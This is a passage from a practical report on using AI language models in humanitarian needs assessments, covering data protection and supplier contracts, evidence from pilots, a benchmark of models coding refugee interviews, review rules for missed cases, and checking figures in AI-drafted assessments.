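In an example with invented numbers, an agency processes 2,000 interviews a year at 6,000 tokens each, or 12 million tokens. A commercial service that charges $5 per million tokens costs $60, and reviewing the contract takes $4,000 of staff time, for a total of $4,060. Running an open-weight model requires a $15,000 server that lasts three years, or $5,000 a year, and a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $40,000 a year, or $8,000. The total is $13,000 a year. Staff time is most of the cost of both options, and an agency can easily forget to budget for it.

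*Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report based partly on 70 interviews, favours reducing risk by having organisations lead their own development, using open-source systems and trusted outside providers. Coppi accepts that most agencies cannot afford this in the short to medium term. The preference also rests on expert opinion, since nobody has compared how often data leak under this arrangement and the alternatives. The ICRC had its own servers, active anti-malware tools and a security budget, and still missed a critical patch. A local NGO with one part-time technician could easily secure a server less well than a large supplier would.

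Private accounts are the easiest option to rule out for interviews, but that ban is probably the hardest to enforce. Coppi notes that people who use AI on their own initiative often choose free or cheap versions, which also tend to perform worse. A ban is unlikely to work unless the agency offers an approved tool that is about as convenient.

For cleaned transcripts, a contracted service is a reasonable choice. If cleaning would destroy the meaning of an interview, or if the supplier's home government might want the data, the agency should use its own hardware or no model at all. A laptop with no internet connection is sometimes enough. It can run a small open-weight model that, though slow, can process a few hundred transcripts overnight. The small model's accuracy needs separate testing. UN agencies can also use the UN International Computing Centre, which offers hosting and a protected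 space for trying out AI tools.

The phrase "our own servers" can also be misleading. If an agency installs an open-weight model on a machine rented from a cloud company, the model's developer never receives the interviews. But the cloud company controls the machine, so the agency needs a contract with that company instead of the developer.

### What the supplier's contract should settle

The supplier should agree not to train models on the agency's text. The clause has to cover both what staff enter and what the model returns, and it should rule out use for broader purposes such as "improving our services". This clause matters more than a promise to delete the data, because nobody can dependably remove one interview from a model already trained on it.

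Suppliers should delete an agency's data within a set number of days, including any copies in logs, in backups or with subcontractors. They may keep text for a time to look for misuse, and their staff may read passages that an automatic filter flags. Such a filter might flag interviews about rape, weapons or armed groups. An agency should therefore ask whether it can opt out of this review and, if it can't, keep such interviews off the service.

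Audit rights let an agency check these promises. A large agency may be able to inspect the supplier's controls. A small one has little bargaining power, but can ask for a recent report by an independent auditor and for a record of who has accessed its data. Even a good audit describes the supplier's controls only during a particular period. Buyers can also state their requirements in advance, as UNHCR did when it published a version of its information security policy for prospective suppliers (UNHCR, 2023).

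The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before it changes the product. Coppi recounts the case of Tessa, a chatbot used by the US National Eating Disorders Association, which gave answers its designers had written in advance. Its supplier upgraded it to generate its own text, and it began to give users potentially harmful answers. The supplier said that the contract allowed the upgrade, while the association said that nobody had told it. Personal data can similarly reach a model without an agency's knowledge if a supplier adds an AI feature to a database or word processor that the agency already uses. Coppi found that algorithmic tools mostly enter humanitarian organisations through updates and add-ons, which an agency would miss if it checked only new purchases.

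Finally, the supplier should have to report a breach within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. People in Gaza waited 17 days to learn that their data had been exposed, and they might have waited longer if a supplier had first taken a week to inform the agency.

### Access, deletion and the written record

Under the Data Responsibility Working Group's guidance, an agency needs a schedule for how long it keeps data and how it destroys them. It may keep sensitive data only as long as the purpose, the law or an audit requires. For the Tarro interviews, the agency might let two people open the originals, give the analysts only the cleaned versions, and delete both a year after it publishes the assessment, unless an audit rule requires it to keep them longer.

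Retrieval systems can bypass these limits. If staff load interviews into one, a colleague who cannot open the restricted folder may still receive passages from it by asking the model about Tarro. The system should search only the documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Staff should also check the output, since a summary can link the women, the well and the hour by combining several transcripts that looked harmless separately.

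The record of all this can fit on a page. For the invented file it might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort 200 interviews by type of need for the district assessment |
| Legal basis and notice | Public interest under the agency's mandate; interviewers explained the use of an outside AI service; 6 people objected, and staff will code their answers by hand |
| Removed | Names, jobs, months of arrival, injuries, places and times of water collection |
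| Test | A local colleague read all 194 remaining transcripts and recognised 3 speakers; staff withdrew those transcripts |
| Where the model runs | Contracted service; no training use; supplier deletes text after 30 days |
| Access and deletion | Originals: 2 named staff; all copies deleted one year after publication |
| Decision | Approved by the data protection lead, with name and date |

The agency can attach this page to the Impact Assessment that SAFE AI requires, but should remove anything that could identify the people involved from any published version. If one of the women in Tarro later asks the agency to delete her interview, staff can use the record to find every copy, including the supplier's.

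## Running a pilot and judging what it shows

Once an agency knows which text it can safely give to a model, it can run a pilot, a limited trial to decide whether to adopt the tool. Much of the AI use that the Humanitarian Leadership Academy surveyed was probably never piloted, since staff mostly started using the tools on their own initiative.

A pilot can show that staff liked a tool, that it saved time, or that its output was right. Any of these can be true without the others. An analyst may enjoy using a tool that writes well but gets a district's population wrong, and a team may save time because nobody checks the drafts.

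### What agencies have tried

GANNET SituationHub, from Data Friendly Space, is one of the deployments closest to needs assessment. It uses retrieval to combine crisis reports into an overview, which analysts review before publication. Mahanta and Johnson (2026), writing from the developer's side in *Beyond the algorithm*, report that after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, not the developer, spotted the propaganda, and Data Friendly Space's staff then removed it. Mahanta and Johnson write that staff kept it out of output that would inform decisions, but also that it entered the analysis before anyone noticed. It is therefore unclear whether aid workers read it.

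The system also cited a UNICEF appeal document but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon. In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it repeatedly merged Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Developers had to reconfigure it to report on each governorate, a smaller administrative area.

Two other agencies use models to draft documents that inform decisions. UNHCR used SHAPE, its internal assistant, to help write its 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh, and staff double-checked the data and the output (UNHCR, 2026). At the Austrian Red Cross, a customised version of ChatGPT drafts summaries of reports on the countries that asylum seekers come from. Staff check the summaries and have caught details that the model invented (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*).

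ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, publishes more than 50,000 reports a year. It worked with the AI company Dataminr on tools to translate reports from Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian into English and to extract figures such as the number of people affected. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* explains that both tools reached the proof-of-concept stage, but staffing changes and a reorganisation ended the work before testing was complete. The pilot's end is therefore not evidence that the models performed badly. However, the extraction work raised unresolved questions about consistency and validation. These questions matter because other services were meant to use the figures without anyone reading the report, and so could miss the year, area and definition that apply to each figure.

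OCHA has also tried software for reviewing funding proposals. The only detailed account is Slalom's *Allocating humanitarian funds to those who need them most*, a case study from the consultancy that built the prototype in under three weeks. OCHA was receiving more than 100 proposals a year, some of them 200 pages long. The prototype, which dates from around the COVID-19 pandemic, scored proposals by how often they used words associated with OCHA's priorities, and was not a language model of today's kind. Frequent mentions of schools and teachers, for example, would raise a proposal's score for education. The score measured relevance to a theme, not the quality of the project or the severity of need, and applicants who knew the method could raise their scores by repeating the right words. Slalom's staff manually reviewed the word associations for bias, but the case study gives no accuracy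 figures and mentions no later use.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a refugee aid organisation, uses AI across 20 projects. One of its services, Signpost, answers displaced people's questions on topics such as registration and legal help. Signpost does not assess needs, but it has published more informative results than the other deployments. In early pilots, a model drafted answers and staff reviewed them before sending them. IRC then built its own platform and has piloted it in eight countries, in some cases letting the system answer people directly. Signpost's roadmap for 2025 included a risk assessment to help managers decide whether to allow direct answers. Another IRC tool, a teaching assistant called aprendIA, has grown from about 400 teachers in north-east Nigeria to 4,700.

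### What the results establish

| Deployment | Staff opinion | Time | Accuracy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANNET SituationHub | Favourable testimonials | No figure | Examples of errors, no rate | Continued, with corrections |
| UNHCR's SHAPE | Praise from an officer | "Enormous" saving, no figure | No figure | Continued |
| Austrian Red Cross summaries | No figure | No figure | Invented details found, no rate | Continued |
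| ReliefWeb and Dataminr | Team found the pilot valuable | No figure | No figure | Stopped before testing was complete |
| OCHA proposal review | A UN official praised the collaboration | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Early Signpost pilots | No figure | Productivity up nearly 70% | Met quality standards about 75% of the time | Redesigned and expanded |

Only Signpost published anything like an error rate. IRC does not say what its quality standards covered, so an answer that failed might have been false, unclear or in the wrong tone. If the model drafts 1,000 answers (an invented total) and 250 fall short, reviewers have to read all 1,000 because they don't know in advance which ones will fail. IRC also concluded that staff had to review every answer, but it does not say whether the 70% productivity gain accounts for that work.

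Testimonials are the weakest evidence. A tool's website rarely quotes people who stopped using it, and one of the testimonials in GANNET's *Human Intelligence Powered by AI* comes from an employee of Data Friendly Space.

None of the six deployments has published evidence that people received more suitable aid or received it sooner. In *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, the funder data.org counts 9,202 people served by Signpost's AI project and 99% uptime. These figures show that the system ran and people used it, but not that its answers were right or led anyone to assistance. Some predictive tools are closer to allocation. WFP's hunger-monitoring platform helps it position resources in Somalia, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) reports that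 flood forecasts in Bangladesh sometimes brought preparedness discussions forward by several days, but not that they changed what people received.

Better evidence on accuracy comes from projects that compared AI with human work. Social Impact, an evaluation firm, has run such comparisons since 2023, most recently with the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency. Social Impact's *From Pilot to Practice* reports strong results and substantial savings for transcription and translation, but says AI was not yet accurate or consistent enough to replace researchers in sorting interview answers or removing identifying details. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that an agency should test each task separately.

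UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, published results from a tool that assesses building damage from satellite images, which scored between 0.84 and 0.94 for similarity to manual assessments. This shows that a humanitarian project can publish such a comparison, although an image model's scores do not indicate how well a language model summarises reports.

Many agencies could produce an error rate with little extra work. Evaluators of UNFPA's humanitarian work, for instance, reviewed every AI output and corrected or discarded those that were inaccurate or biased. Staff who do this are already finding errors, so they would only need to record how many outputs they checked, how many they corrected or discarded, and why. The resulting rate would cover only the errors they noticed.

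### Net time saved

A fair estimate of the time a model saves includes the time spent checking its output. Suppose an analyst takes 16 hours to write a district assessment, including checking the figures. With a model, drafting takes 4 hours and checking takes 6, so the saving is 6 hours, not the 12 you would get by counting only the drafting.

Some drafts will also be unusable. If the analyst discards one in five after checking it and starts again by hand, the average rises by a fifth of 16 hours, or 3.2 hours.

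| What the agency counts | Average hours with the model | Saving against 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | 4 | 12 |
| Drafting and checking | 10 | 6 |
| Drafting, checking and one discarded draft in five | 13.2 | 2.8 |

Some staff's hours also cost more than others'. If the analyst earns $20 an hour and only a specialist on $40 an hour can do the checking, the assessment costs $320 without the model. With the model, drafting costs $80 and checking costs $240, which is also $320, before counting any discarded drafts. The agency saves six hours but no money, and it uses more of the time of a specialist who may be hard to replace.

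Setting up the tool also takes time. If training, configuration and data-protection work take 60 hours, the agency needs ten assessments to recover that time at a saving of 6 hours each, or about 21 at a saving of 2.8 hours each.

A pilot should also record what staff do with the time they save. A UNHCR officer said that using AI on the Bangladesh strategy gave staff more time to sit with refugees and local people and to test assumptions. If that is typical, it could be a larger benefit than faster drafting. Staff could check this by logging the hours they spend on interviews before and during the pilot.

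### A pilot that would support a decision

An agency can first test a model on past emergencies, where mistakes harm nobody and later evidence shows what conditions were like. In a hypothetical design, the agency chooses 12 emergencies and collects only the documents available when staff had to make decisions. Six analysts each write four assessments, two with the model and two without, and never cover the same emergency twice. The resulting 24 assessments include one of each kind for every emergency. Because every analyst works both ways, a few unusually skilled people cannot make the model look better than it is. Agencies can find suitable participants, since researchers have already tested an experimental reporting system with UNICEF analysts.

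The model may have learned during training how an emergency turned out, or it could look up the outcome online. The agency should therefore prefer emergencies more recent than the model's training data, and switch off web search. If few people died after an assessment warned of famine, the warning may have been wrong, or aid may have arrived in time. A household survey from soon after the assessment date is therefore a better standard than a death count a year later.

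The documents should include difficult cases. GANNET's failures suggest three: a piece of propaganda formatted as a situation report, an appeal document from the wrong country, and two neighbouring areas with very different needs. The pilot should also include some emergencies with few reports, or with reports mainly in local languages, because an average over well-documented crises could hide poor performance elsewhere.

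Two graders then separately check each assessment against the sources and the later evidence, without knowing whether the analyst used a model. All the assessments need the same layout, since formatting can reveal that a model was used. At the end, the graders guess which assessments involved the model. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind.

The graders also class each error by its likely consequence:

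| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change who receives aid or expose someone to harm | The draft assigns one district's displaced people to another |
| Serious | Misleads readers but would not change the decision | The draft presents last year's funding total as this year's |
| Minor | An editor could correct it without the sources | The draft misspells the name of a town |

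How serious an error is depends partly on its direction. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* compares AI and human screening of applications to its social innovation competitions. In eight of the ten disagreements it describes, the AI passed an application that people had failed. These errors are safer because a later reviewer can still reject the application, whereas one that the AI wrongly fails may get no second look. Similarly, leaving a district off a shortlist is usually worse than including one that a committee later removes.

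In one of the other two cases, a second review found that the AI was right and the human reviewers were wrong. Graders should therefore not treat an earlier human decision as the correct answer. They also need to check some cases where the human and the model agree, since both can make the same mistake.

Before the pilot starts, the agency should decide which results would lead it to stop. It might decide not to adopt the model if more than one critical error survives checking, if the assessments written with the model contain more critical errors than the others, or if the net time saving is under three hours. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* reports that UNHCR set one such threshold for a legal research assistant, aiming to cut preliminary research time by 30% within 12 months of full deployment. But a tool could meet a time target while making serious errors. Users of the assistant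 also grade its output on correctness and three other criteria, but ITU explains that these grades are used to revise the assistant's instructions. Improving a tool this way is sensible, but a fair test then needs documents that nobody used to adjust it.

Finding no critical errors in a small pilot does not prove that they are rare. If none appears in 12 assessments, the true rate could still be as high as about 22%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the agency would need about 300 assessments without a critical error. Twelve assessments are enough to reject a poor tool or to justify continued use with full checking, but not to justify checking less.

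The invented pilot would take 312 hours of analysts' time, at 16 hours for each assessment without the model and 10 hours for each one with it. If each grader spends three hours on each assessment, grading adds 144 hours, for a total of 456. The net saving is 6 hours per assessment, so the agency would have to complete 76 more assessments with the model to recover that time. Few local organisations write that many, so it would make sense for several agencies to share one pilot and publish the results.

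Smaller uses need less testing. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, designed a test in which ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot each summarised six documents for each of four donors, or 72 summaries in total. A small team could copy that design to test a model on background reading. For tidying meeting notes, an hour of comparison is probably enough.

Models change quickly, and a pilot's results may not hold for the next version. The agency should repeat at least part of the test after each major update, and a contract that requires advance notice of changes gives it time to do this. It should also keep the test documents and the graders' notes private so that they do not enter a new model's training data. Someone has to be responsible for this work after the pilot. Utkar warns that without clear responsibility and long-term support, tools can end up as unused prototypes.

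If the model passes tests on past emergencies, the agency can run it alongside a live response without letting staff use its output, then compare that output with what staff decided. It would make sense to measure the model's effect on aid only after that. For example, the agency could randomly choose which field offices use the model, with the usual checks, and compare how many qualifying households the two groups of offices miss and how many days aid takes to arrive. Randomised trials are possible in humanitarian work. IRC (2026) ran one on a learning programme without AI for children in refugee settings in Ethiopia. The trial included a cost analysis, so IRC reported both what the children learned and the cost of $40 per child.

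## Checking how models sort interviews and community feedback

Coding, or sorting answers into categories of need, is an early step in an assessment, and evidence that a model misfiles there may never reach the people who make decisions. Consider this invented answer from a household interview:

> My son had a fever, so I carried him to the clinic. The nurse heard my language and said the medicine was finished. Then she gave some to the woman behind me, who speaks like her.

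The clinic turned the woman away because of her ethnicity, though she never says so. A hurried coder or a model may notice the fever and the missing medicine and choose the code "medical treatment". If an agency receives 200 such answers under that code, it will probably send more medicine, which the nurse can still refuse to give to the same people. If the answers are coded as "discrimination", the agency has a reason to raise this with whoever runs the clinic and to help these families get care elsewhere.

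The code also determines who learns about the case. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) classes discrimination by aid workers as sensitive feedback. Its guide *How to Handle Sensitive Feedback* (2022) requires staff to refer such feedback to a designated person and move it from the general data to storage that only people with the training and responsibility to act can open. If a model files the answer under "medical treatment", nobody refers it, and it stays where many more people can read it.

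### How people code an answer

IFRC's *Feedback Tool 20* (2025) gives a simple procedure for human coders. They split the text into units with one meaning each and give each unit the most specific code that fits from the codebook, a list of codes with definitions and examples. They use two codes if a statement has two distinct meanings, and "Other" if no code fits. A second person reviews all the coding at first, though spot checks may be enough later.

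IFRC also tells coders to keep to the literal meaning of a statement. Taken strictly, that rule could leave the woman's answer under "medical treatment", since she reports only what the nurse said and did. The agency should settle such cases in its codebook before anyone starts coding. A suitable rule might read: "Use 'discrimination' when someone gets worse treatment than others because of who they are, even if the speaker does not call it that. Add the service as a second code." The second code lets the health team still see the report of fever.

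### The KoboToolbox benchmark

In the most detailed test of current models on this task, researchers at KoboToolbox, McGill University and Harvard University compared 46 configurations of 20 models with expert human coders (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*).

The 150 English interview transcripts are synthetic because people in real interviews had not agreed to this use of their words. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from outlines that specified the needs, the style of speech and the length. Each transcript answers a question about the needs that aid has not met in a camp. Many are deliberately hard to code, with competing needs, digressions or translated idioms.

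Two coders with humanitarian experience independently chose the primary need in each transcript from nine categories. These included "inclusivity" (which covers discrimination), "other" and "unrelated response". The coders disagreed on eight transcripts (5.3%), and a lead researcher settled those. Each configuration then coded every transcript seven times with the same codebook, and its most frequent answer counted as its final code.

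### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Marston and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 answers, and each files 90 under "food" and 10 under "physical safety". They disagree on 8 answers, so they agree on 92%. Because so many answers are filed under "food", chance alone would produce only about 18 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. The low score reflects poor agreement on "physical safety". Of the 14 answers that either coder filed there, only 6 got that code from both.

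By the usual convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable. But a high alpha shows little about how well a model codes any single category. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. In the benchmark, 19 transcripts tested whether models recognised discrimination. A model that missed all 19 and coded the other 131 correctly would still score about 0.85, above the 0.80 threshold.

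### What the benchmark found

Thirty-two of the 46 configurations reached 0.80. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro with medium reasoning, scored 0.922, and the two human coders scored 0.938 against each other. The model is probably further from the experts than these scores suggest. If the lead researcher always sided with one of the two coders when they disagreed, the coders differed from the final answers on an average of four transcripts each, and the best model on about 11.

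But most aid agencies don't have two experts with plenty of time. Marston and colleagues suggest that the top models may be more consistent than the programme staff who usually do this work under pressure. They did not test this, but evidence from political science makes it plausible. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for statements about European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

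Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised scores most for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.651 to 0.838, and Gemma 4 31B from 0.733 to 0.868. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed, and GPT-5.4 scored higher with a little reasoning (0.899) than with the most (0.844). An agency should therefore test the setting it plans to use rather than assume that the most expensive one is best.

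The researchers then examined the best configuration of each of the 14 models that had reached 0.80. Physical safety caused disproportionate errors in at least 13, whereas medical treatment did so in only three. None was strong at recognising needs outside the listed categories, such as clothing or electricity. Some models seem to have relied on keywords, for instance coding answers as "education" when they mentioned children but had nothing to do with learning. Six models were weak at recognising discrimination and tended to code the withheld service instead.

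Marston and colleagues think safety and discrimination are hard to classify because people often imply them, sometimes to avoid the danger of speaking openly. That is probably true of real interviews, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because the instructions for writing its transcripts discouraged clearly labeling any kind of need unless the outline called for a direct style.

The reliable models also gave a transcript the same code in all seven runs. That is useful for reproducing an analysis, but it means rerunning a model will not reveal its mistakes.

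### How far the results apply

Real interviews contain dialects, poor translations and distress that synthetic ones may lack. The benchmark covers only one question and nine categories, and its answers are all in English and under 150 words. One of the tested models wrote the transcripts, which may have given it an advantage. KoboToolbox is also not neutral, because it develops AI coding tools and its co-founders, Vinck and Pham, helped write the paper. The human coders had no part in writing the prompts, and the researchers published results for every configuration, but nobody outside the team has repeated the test.

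The ratings for discrimination are especially uncertain because they rest on 19 transcripts. A model rated "strong" missed at most one of them, and a model rated "weak" missed at least four. The true detection rate could be as low as 74% for a model that missed one, and anywhere from about 54% to 94% for a model that missed four.

Earlier researchers had tested models on real interviews with refugees, although Marston and colleagues describe their study as the first direct evidence on humanitarian data. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) used interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 made errors that varied with characteristics such as refugee status, sex and education. Secular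 hopes were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's.

Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. An agency can have people code a sample of answers and compare the model's errors for women and men, or for refugees and hosts. If the model misses safety concerns more often in women's answers, surveying more people will not correct the bias.

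### Reviewing by theme

Marston and colleagues propose varying human review by category. Staff would spot-check answers coded as food or medical treatment, where the best models did well, and systematically review those coded as physical safety, inclusivity, income, or water and sanitation.

This puts reviewers' time into the categories that are hard for models, but the cases a model misses end up in other categories. When a model misses discrimination at a clinic, it files the answer under "medical treatment", which staff would check only lightly. The researchers recognise that coding an answer as food can hide a safety problem, and they want software to show reviewers the secondary themes in each answer as well as the main one. That would help only if the model detects the discrimination.

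The same problem affects the choice of model. The researchers shortlisted models that assigned an unrelated code to fewer than 1% of transcripts. Only one open-weight model met this threshold, which matters to agencies that need to run a model on their own servers because their interviews are too sensitive to send elsewhere.

| Model and setting | Alpha | Unconnected codes | Recognising discrimination | Open-weight |
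|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium reasoning | 0.922 | 0.9% | Strong | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low thinking | 0.853 | 0.7% | Strong | No |
| o3, low reasoning | 0.860 | 0.3% | Weak | No |
| GPT-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 0.876 | 0.6% | Weak | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 0.868 | 1.2% | Strong | Yes |

GPT-oss-120b passed the filter and Gemma 4 31B failed it, but Gemma was better at recognising discrimination. The filter does not catch the error in the clinic example because "medical treatment" is related to the woman's answer. The benchmark's overall relevance score even gives half credit for choosing an important secondary need. The difference between 0.6% and 1.2% is about one transcript in 150. For interviews about protection, Gemma therefore seems a better starting point than GPT-oss-120b, though an agency should confirm that on its own data.

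### Finding the cases a model missed

Suppose a model codes 10,000 answers, of which 500 concern discrimination. It finds 75% of those 500 and wrongly labels 25 other answers as concerning discrimination.

| | Concerns discrimination | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed under "discrimination" | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Filed elsewhere | 125 | 9,475 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A careful reviewer who reads all 400 answers the model coded as "discrimination" will remove the 25 false positives but find none of the 125 relevant answers the model missed. The coded answers will look good because the model's precision, the share of answers under a code that belong there, is 94%. Its recall, the share of relevant answers it found, is only 75%.

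The gap between precision and recall can be much wider. When Tai and Li had a model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan, its precision for government attacks on civilians was 85% and its recall was 46%. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one of the researchers audited, for each code, 60 passages that a model had marked as matching. This was a sensible way to study false positives, but it can't reveal missed cases.

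Reviewers therefore have to search the other 9,600 answers, where missed cases make up about 1.3%. A random sample of 100 would contain one or two on average, and would contain none about 27% of the time. Reading everything would find most of them but would defeat the purpose of using a model. A practical rule combines a full check of the protection codes with a targeted search and a sample:

1. A person reads every answer that the model files under a protection code, such as "discrimination" or "physical safety".
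2. The model goes through all the other answers again with a yes-or-no question about each concern. For discrimination, it could be: "Did anyone refuse, delay or worsen a service because of who the speaker is?" The instructions tell it to answer yes when in doubt, and a person reads every answer that it flags.
3. A person reads a random sample of what remains. If it contains a missed case, staff search further in the pile where they found it.

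Suppose the second step flags 800 answers, including 100 of the 125 missed cases. Staff have now found 475 of the 500 cases, and 25 remain among the other 8,800 answers. If they read 300 of those answers and find no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%, so up to about 88 of the 8,800 could still concern discrimination. Staff can say they have probably found at least 84% of the cases, but not that they have found them all.

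Lawyers who use software to search large document collections face the same problem. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains how to estimate it from a sample. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that vendors and commentators have greatly exaggerated how precisely such samples can measure recall.

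The second step is the least certain part of the rule because the model may miss the same answers twice. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models missed about 80% of the Bengali social media posts that people had marked as hateful. Staff can first test the question on answers that people have already coded, and try a different model if the results are poor. Reviewers should also read each answer before they see the model's code or explanation, so that neither influences their judgement.

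Staff should carry out the first two steps as the answers arrive. According to *Defining the Communication Channels for a Feedback Mechanism* (2025), they need to share reports of spoiled food, security risks or signs of an outbreak immediately with the person best placed to respond. The random sample can wait until the end of the week. A reviewer who finds a missed case should refer it to the designated person and should not investigate it or trace the speaker.

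### Correcting the totals

An assessment often needs to report how common a problem is, which is a different task from finding each case. A model can get the total right even when it codes individual answers wrongly. If the model had wrongly added 125 answers instead of 25, it would have reported exactly 500 cases and still missed 125 people.

Analysts can correct a total without finding every case if people have coded a representative sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction for this:

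true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the reported share is 4%, recall is 75%, and the false positive rate is 25 out of 9,500, or 0.26%. The formula gives 5%, or 500 answers, which is correct. For very rare problems, false positives distort the total more than missed cases do. If one answer in 1,000 concerns a problem, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the reported cases are wrong. The correction is only as accurate as the sample it is based on, and it does not help the 125 people whose answers were put in the wrong category.

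### What the checking costs

Marston and colleagues estimate that models cut coding time by 94%. Their experts each needed 7.5 hours to code 150 transcripts, while requesting the codes in KoboToolbox would take 25 minutes. The estimate excludes time spent checking the codes, on the grounds that human coding needs checking too.

Under the review rule, staff in the example read 400 answers in the first step, 800 in the second and 300 in the third. At three minutes each, that takes 75 hours. Requesting the codes at the benchmark's pace adds 28 hours, for a total of 103. One person coding all 10,000 answers by hand would need 500 hours, so the saving is about 79%, not counting any review of the human coding. Each further concern, such as child protection or sexual exploitation, adds answers to read. A small survey may not justify the set-up, since a person could code 150 answers in a day.

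### Using errors to repair the codebook

Reviewers can also use the errors they find to decide what to fix. For each frequent confusion between codes, Tai and Li read five to ten of the affected texts and ask whether the written rules clearly support one code. If they do and the model chose another, a better prompt or a different model may help. If the rules are vague or contradict each other, the agency should rewrite them. Sometimes the human coder, not the model, made the mistake.

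When Tai and Li tested clearer coding rules on new texts, the rules reduced the targeted errors in both codebooks, though some revisions helped one model but not another. The "Other" category had the lowest score in the codebook on political violence, and none of the 14 models in the KoboToolbox benchmark was strong at using "Other". Reviewers should therefore look for needs that have no code. If dozens of people ask for heating and the model files their answers under "income", the agency may need to add a code for heating and then recode the earlier answers.

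## Checking figures and sources in a drafted assessment

Readers of a needs assessment mostly act on its numbers. A wrong number can look as plausible as a correct one, so a reviewer who only reads the draft will miss most errors.

### How a figure goes wrong

Kelda is an invented district of 100,000 people that flooded in March. In June, a model drafts an assessment of it and makes seven mistakes.

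| Error | Draft | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | 7,400 children are out of school | No document counts children out of school |
| Real figure, wrong source | The health ministry counted 310 cholera cases | An NGO's clinics counted 310; the ministry counted 190 |
| Out of date | 34,000 displaced people live in Kelda | 34,000 did in March; by June, 6,000 had gone home |
| Wrong area | 55,000 people in Kelda town need safe water | 55,000 people in the whole district need it |
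| People affected reported as people in need | 70,000 people need aid | The flood affected 70,000 people, and fewer need aid |
| Range turned into one number | 12,000 people have no shelter | Between 6,000 and 12,000 people have none |
| Overlapping groups added together | 125,000 people need aid | 40,000 need food aid, 55,000 water and 30,000 protection, and many need more than one |

Searching the documents for each number would show that two of them, the 7,400 children and the total of 125,000, appear in no source. The other five do appear in a source, so someone who finds them there may wrongly conclude that the draft is correct.

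The number of people affected is easy to confuse with the number of people in need because the same documents often contain both. *Module 3 Protection PiN Methodology Note*, guidance for protection staff, defines people in need as a subset of the people affected. Under the IASC manual, when analysts set the scope of the analysis, they estimate how many people each shock affected. The sectors estimate needs later. A model that reads only the early worksheets will therefore find the number of people affected but not the number in need.

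Organisations also define "in need" differently. FEWS NET (2026), a famine early-warning service funded by the US government, uses "population in need" for people who require urgent food assistance, whether or not they already receive it. The count excludes people who need only medical care or shelter. FEWS NET also publishes a yearly peak, the highest number it expects during the year, and notes that the IPC calculates its figure differently. A draft that compares FEWS NET's peak for one year with an IPC estimate for a single month of the next could report a fall in hunger that didn't happen.

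### Why sector figures cannot be added together

The total of 125,000 counts some people in Kelda two or three times. *JIAF Questions and Answers* gives the example of a displaced child who needs a school place and also walks far to collect water. She belongs in both the education and water figures, but the overall number of people in need should include her only once. The mistake is easy to spot in Kelda because the total exceeds the population, but the same total would not look wrong in a district of 300,000 people.

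Based on the three sector figures alone, the true total could be anywhere from 55,000, the number of people who need water, to the full population of 100,000, depending on how much the groups overlap. Under JIAF, partners choose a figure using a convention called the "Mosaic Method" in slides from the Global Protection Cluster (2023). They take the highest sector figure that they have validated, in the smallest unit for which they have reliable evidence. If that unit is the district, the method gives a figure of 55,000 people in need for Kelda.

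The total of 55,000 is the lowest that the sector figures allow, so it can be an undercount. If 10,000 of the people who need food already have safe water, at least 65,000 people need some form of aid. When automatic or manual flags suggest a problem with an area's sector figures, partners discuss the area and can agree on a different total. An analyst who doubts the 55,000 should raise it with them, because changing an agreed figure only in the draft will make it contradict the other documents in the response.

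The choice of unit can change the answer even when the sector totals stay the same. Suppose the sectors have reliable figures for displaced people and for other residents of Kelda:

| Group | Food | Water | Protection | People in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced people | 25,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
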